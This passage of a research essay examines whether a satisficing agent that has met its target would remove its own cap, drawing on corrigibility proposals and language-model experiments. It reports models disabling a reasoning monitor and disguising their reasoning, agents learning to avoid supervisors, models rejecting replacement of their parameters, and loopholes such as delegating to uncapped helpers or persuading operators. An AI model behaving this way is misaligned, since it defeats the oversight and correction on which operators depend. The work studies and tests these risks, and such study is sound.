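| Disable the channel, then run the workshop | 8.50 | 8.60 |

The agent earns the most reward by running the workshop and accepting updates. The reward doesn't depend on the content of an update, so the agent accepts a cap of 5, a cap of 20 or a switch to staples equally readily.

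Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs no worse before the first update request than it would with the original goal, provided that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has and that the original goal places no value on the agent's having any particular goal. A preference for having a cap may violate the second condition, but a penalty for removing one doesn't. So the transformation works more easily with a rule about what the agent does to itself than with a preference for keeping its cap.

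Another theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, because it receives the bonus before it acts and changing the goal would come too late to increase it. A satisfied satisficer already lacks that incentive, but it also lacks a reason to leave its cap alone, and the theorem does not provide one. If capped and uncapped successors are both certain to make 9 clips, creating either one earns 9 plus the bonus. The transformation on its own probably would not stop a satisfied agent from removing its cap.

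Hudson's extension for successors comes closer. It penalizes any action on a list of actions that create incorrigible agents, and the penalty is larger than the whole range of values that actions can have. If conversion were on the list, even 600,000 expected clips would not outweigh the penalty. But Hudson assumes that the list exists, and suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Deleting a satisficer's threshold from its code involves no training, so designers would have to add that action to the list.

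In one of Hudson's tests, an agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it will probably receive an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 fruits per run under supervision, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents, and they also picked fewer ripe fruits. Banning refusal therefore isn't enough, because an agent can learn to avoid the people who might correct it. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95% to 98% of updates.

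Hudson also asked three language models to cheat on coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning and could shut them down. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt based on the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, but it explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The new prompt also dropped an instruction to avoid getting caught, which may account for some of that fall.

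Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Hudson's theorem is a partial answer, but the other two designs have obvious drawbacks. Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action. Holtman's agent plans as if no correction will come, and in one simulation it spent its last step before the correction improving a petrol assembly line that it never used.

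### Ways around a penalty

Penalizing an agent for removing its cap might only push it toward a workaround, just as penalizing deception might. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If the rule forbids deleting the cap, the agent could raise it to 10³⁰, give the work to an uncapped helper, or persuade an operator to delete the cap.

The problem is worst for an agent below its threshold, because it may badly need what a maximizer could produce. A satisfied satisficer has no reason to look for a loophole, though it may still use one if its tie-breaking rule happens to select it.

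Hudson agrees that designers can't list every way to block an update, since an AI may notice channels that people have missed. Free refusal avoids the need for a list, because an AI that can refuse an update without loss has no motive to block it in a way that involves a loss. This works for updates because no other way of avoiding one involves less loss than refusing it. Removing a cap has no comparable free alternative, so Hudson's extension still needs a list. Nayebi argues that the fourth goal is broad enough to catch true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. That depends on whether the designers' range of aims includes something the statements would affect.

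### Influence over the operators

An agent that accepts every authorized change can lose its cap by getting someone to authorize the removal. If the operators ask the agent whether a cap of 20 would be safe, its answer may determine what they do. A satisfied satisficer would answer honestly only by chance, because its goal gives it no reason to prefer an honest answer.

Holtman's layer removes the agent's incentive to influence when the button is pressed. But the 2020 version cites a later paper by Holtman, which describes an agent that meets all the formal requirements but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". Holtman also warns that agents that learn their goals from people's feedback may manipulate people into giving feedback that makes the goals easier to achieve. The danger is greatest when feedback can make the agent less willing to accept further feedback.

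Hudson's agent gets its bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. Hudson acknowledges that the agent might still prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. Nayebi's 2026 version addresses persuasion directly by counting a change the agent gets people to make as one of the agent's own effects.

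Thorstad doubts that agents should always avoid influencing these decisions. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it may be good for the agent to encourage people to shut it down. A ban on all influence could therefore keep an agent from warning its operators that the cap they chose is dangerous.

### Who controls the channel

Rules about authorized changes need some way to recognize authorization, such as a password or a secret key. An agent that can rewrite its cap may be able to rewrite that mechanism too. The operators could also break the mechanism by accident. If they installed a cap of 20 and left out the code that checks for later commands, the agent might not accept any further corrections.

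Holtman suggests having a remote center regularly send the agent signed permission to keep its present goal. The operators press the button by stopping the messages, so a broken connection also counts as a press. To keep its old goal after a press, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key. Holtman proves that, under the layer's assumptions, the agent also has an incentive to preserve the instructions it will follow after a press, as long as there is some chance of a press.

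Hudson's agent accepts any goal that comes through the designated channel, including one that would make it refuse all later updates. The operators would therefore need to transform each new goal before installing it. Hudson also warns that someone could use the channel to make an AI serve private interests, and calls for care in deciding who may use it and for what.

Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent whose goals an attacker has overwritten, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes a check of its first thousand steps could still remove its cap on the next one.

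These designs all depend on people specifying the channel correctly. Yudkowsky's "hard problem of corrigibility" is to build an agent that reasons as if it may be flawed in ways it can't see, and lets people correct it for that reason. Such an agent would let its operators repair a badly designed channel as well as a badly chosen cap.

Training might produce something like this without a formal design. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that corrigibility is a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. Training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could have this effect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the opposite possibility, that training produces agents that scheme to protect their goals, and left the question open. According to *The Veto Variable*, no result has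 settled it yet.

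## What trained models show

The arguments so far concern idealized agents with an explicit threshold, which few AI systems in use have. People give a language model a target by writing it in the prompt or rewarding it in training, and only experiments can show how the model treats that target. A brief search found no experiment that gave an agent a target it had already met, offered it several changes to its own design, and recorded whether it chose the one that removed its limit, though some experiments come close.

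### Models that edit their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version and tried it in test conversations, then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the model to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and gave it no goal in the rest. There were 54 runs, normally limited to 20 rounds of changes.

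Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs by hand, and the model was still elaborating its prompt at version 101. In general, the choice of model mattered more than the instruction.

With more rounds, an agent that picks its redesigns at random would be more likely to lose its cap. But none of Stroganov's models started with a cap to delete or a target that defined "enough". An earlier study, *GPT-4 implicitly values identity preservation*, also let a model edit the values in its own prompt.

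*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) came closer to reproducing the satisficer's tie. Hao and Ho trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, its running process or its goal. The models then had to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to end one of these, for instance by replacing the model's objective. The scenarios ruled out any difference in task performance, reliability or cost. Hao and Ho sampled 64 answers per scenario from each trained model and varied the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first one.

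Models trained to identify with their parameters rejected replacement of those parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often. The training statements described what the model is, without including preferences or intentions, and this was enough to change its choice when performance didn't favor either option. A designer might try describing the cap to a model as part of what it is, though the small effect for goals is not encouraging.

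*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a test question in which the model must accept or refuse a new core goal "with equal helpfulness and dangers as the previous one". Some versions of the prompt include sample answers that accept such changes, so the replies partly measure how easily a prompt can influence the model. Neither this question nor Hao and Ho's scenarios involve a target the agent has met or a limit it could remove.

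### Holding a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested the more basic question of whether a model respects a limit at all. It used two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simulations of 100 steps, with ten trials per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a bodily level near a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat at each step, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Too much was as bad as too little, and both models mostly succeeded in staying near the target.

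When they had to hold two levels at once, both models sometimes kept one near its target and drove the other far above its own. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units for the second level at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. Its consumption kept rising, with a few interruptions, to 325 units at step 99, and the level finished 10,978 above its target of 100. In another trial, the model behaved correctly for about 40 steps before it began to overconsume, and finished 227 above the target.

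In another simulation, each extra unit of a resource earned a smaller reward than the last, so the best policy was to collect two resources evenly. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began evenly, but from step 11 it pursued only one resource and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that once models switch to this behavior, they "usually do not recover", even with plenty of room left in their context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once). One of their hypotheses is that models imitate their own recent outputs. The sequence 15, 20, 25 fits this well, since a program trained to predict text could easily continue it. Another is that models fall back on maximizing because training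 with rewards usually favors it.

It is hard to judge how common these failures are, because *BioBlue* gives no failure rates and its tables show trials chosen to illustrate the problem. The models also earned some reward for consumption itself, which gave them an incentive to overconsume. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Drifting past a cap or removing it

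In *BioBlue*, the models that went far past their targets drifted there under fixed instructions that they had no chance to change, which is different from choosing to remove a cap. They were failing by the standard they had been given. A satisfied satisficer that turns itself into a maximizer breaks no rule, because its own standard allows the change.

A reminder, or a separate program that blocks consumption above the target, might prevent drift, but neither would give a satisficer a reason to reject a maximizer as its successor. Drift casts doubt on a different assumption, that an agent told to stop at "enough" will keep doing so until its design changes.

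In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers rewrote an agent's system prompt partway through a task to give it an environmental goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The paper leaves open whether they didn't notice the change or chose to ignore it, and behavior alone may not reveal which. An experiment on caps could avoid this ambiguity by explicitly letting the agent choose whether to remove its cap.

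### Agents trained to reach a number

Designers can also build a target into the learning rule. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes an internship project that Jobst Heitzig supervised before SatisfIA began. It cites Armstrong's argument as a reason to avoid satisficing. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The project's agents instead looked for an action, or a mixture of two, whose estimate equaled a target.

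Early results were promising in a game of repeatedly choosing among slot machines, but worse in more complex settings. Early in training, the agents underestimated how much reward their actions would bring, so they began each game with the highest-reward actions and overshot the target. They later learned to avoid rewards toward the end of the game to bring the total back down.

A maximizer is less sensitive to this kind of error. If every estimate is half the true value, the ranking of the actions is still correct, so a maximizer picks the best one. But with the same estimates, an agent aiming for 5 picks an action that is really worth 10. It can therefore exceed its target even though it follows its rule exactly. Subtracting each reward from the remaining target is a simple correction, and it gave more stable results than the project's more elaborate method. But it can leave the agent with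 an impossible task. For example, an agent with a target of 10 that has already received 15 needs −5 from the rest of the game.

The learner in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* follows a rule that could break a satisficer's tie. It scores each action as

(share of past trials) × (average payoff − satisfaction level)

Suppose the paperclip agent used this rule with a satisfaction level of 9 and had always run its workshop, which makes 9.5 clips on average. The workshop scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Conversion scores 0, no matter how many clips it would make, because the agent has never tried it, so the agent stays as it is. If the workshop's average fell to 8, its score would be −1, and the agent would prefer almost anything untried. In the paper, too, the learner never stops exploring if its satisfaction level is too high. However, the rule is meant for choices that an agent can repeat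 many times, and conversion may happen only once.

*Sat-EnQ* (2025) turns satisficers into an optimizer on purpose. It trains several small networks with a limit on how fast their value estimates can grow, combines them into a larger network, and then trains that network to maximize in the usual way. None of these agents failed catastrophically, while half of those trained by a standard method did. The agents in these three studies could not edit their own learning rules.

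### Why current models stop

Participants in the February 2026 LessWrong discussion of open-ended goals disagreed about whether current language models are satisficers in the everyday sense of doing enough and then stopping. The person who started the discussion saw no sign of models chasing certainty, and argued that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has achieved the goal the subgoal served. On this view, open-ended goals are more likely to come from training on open-ended tasks, or from a reward that accumulates without end.

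Another participant objected that many training objectives, such as "be helpful", have no natural end point. The reply was that developers already train models to be helpful and the models "stop just fine", although maximizing user engagement might be different.

The objector attributed the stopping to limited capability, meaning that models handle long contexts badly and learn too little from them. The objector also expected the change to maximizing to be sudden, which would make current models a poor guide, except perhaps for a model that researchers had built to study the problem. That makes the prediction hard to test before it comes true. A third participant expected people to ask capable AIs to make the world much better, which would lead to open-ended behavior.

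The experiments don't fit either position neatly. GPT-4o, the oldest model in Stroganov's study, was the least likely to stop, and the small models in *BioBlue* sometimes escalated without limit. These results count against the view that models stop because they are weak, since weaker models should then generally stop sooner. They also count against any general claim that language models satisfice. Stroganov concludes that a model's tendency to stop varies independently of its other capabilities.

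### Satisfying what is cheap

Redwood Research's satiation proposal addresses the possibility that an AI will have wants its developers did not intend. It covers wants that are easy to satisfy, especially a desire for a high score on the task at hand. Developers can give the AI a high score without letting that score influence the model they deploy. The proposal does not cover a desire to influence deployed models, to affect things far away or in the distant future, or to cause harm.

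Almost anyone will lie or steal if there is no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. Developers would likewise satisfy any of the AI's wants that require few resources, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. In return, they hope it will stay under that control, reveal what it wants and be harder for adversaries to win over. They also hope it will put more honest effort into safety research, where people often can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

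To set the reward, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed amount and, say, a 99% chance of the easily provided outcome it wants most. They would adjust the amount until the AI was roughly indifferent. If the AI was 90% confident that the developers would keep providing the reward, its desire for that outcome would give it a reason to seize control only if its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

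Redwood Research admits that this is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be that confident of success. Even if an AI's modest wants are satisfied, its ambitious ones may direct most of what it does, though they make up only a tenth of its motivation. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In two informal trials with charity donations as payment, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having wants of this kind.

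The argument for indifference adds a limit that applies however powerful the AI is, since satisfying an AI does not in itself give it a reason to stay easy to satisfy. If an AI cares only about its reward on the present task, then once that reward is secure, it loses nothing if a change makes its later versions insatiable. Redwood Research worries that further training could have this effect, and such an AI would have no reason to prevent it or warn anyone.

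Withholding payment for bad behavior would deter some AIs from removing their own limits. Suppose an AI that removed its limits had a 1% chance of being caught and losing a payment worth 0.99. An AI that maximized its expected payment would refuse to remove them if it had nothing to gain. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would have no reason to refuse, because its expected payment would still be about 0.98 (0.99 × 0.99).

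### An experiment on a satisfied agent

A direct test would give an agent a target it has already met and let it edit its own instructions. The following design is a sketch, not a published protocol. A language model runs a simulated workshop. Its instructions tell it to accept any plan with an expected output of at least 9 clips, and not to pursue more once it has reached that level. The simulator forecasts 9.5 clips. The operators then let the agent choose one of five options:

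| Option | What frequent choice would suggest |
|---|---|
| Leave the instructions alone | A tendency to stay as it is |
| Reword them without changing their meaning | A liking for edits as such |
| Delete a rule about the color of the boxes | A liking for fewer restrictions of any kind |
| Switch to staples once the clips are in storage | Little attachment to its present goal |
| Delete the limit on output | A preference for removing the cap |

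Deleting the limit would raise the forecast to 600,000 clips in half of the runs, but in the other half a wire shortage would keep the forecast at 9.5. Both outcomes are equally good by a satisficer's criterion, so a model that deleted the limit much more often in the first half would show a preference for more clips.

Each option should appear equally often in each position on the list. The experimenters should also vary how many commands each edit takes, from one to twenty, and sometimes make an edit use up 0.3 clips, which leaves the forecast above 9. If the choice depends on position, the agent is probably taking the first acceptable option. If it depends on the number of commands, the agent is probably minimizing effort. An agent that picks at random would delete the limit about 20% of the time.

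Some comparison runs should start with a forecast of 8.5, which gives the agent a reason to change. Others should state the goal as a range from 9 to 11 clips, or give no limit. Separate copies of the model should identify which options meet the target, to check that the model understands the instructions. After each choice, the agent should work under its edited instructions, because it might delete the limit and still stop at ten clips, or keep the limit and exceed it. A simple program with a hard-coded threshold and a known tie-break could choose from the same list, to confirm that the test detects a real tie.

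With 400 runs per condition, an observed rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If no agent deleted its limit in 400 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75% per review. At that rate, an agent that reviewed its instructions 100 times would have about a 53% chance of deleting its limit, so some runs should have the same agent review its instructions many times.
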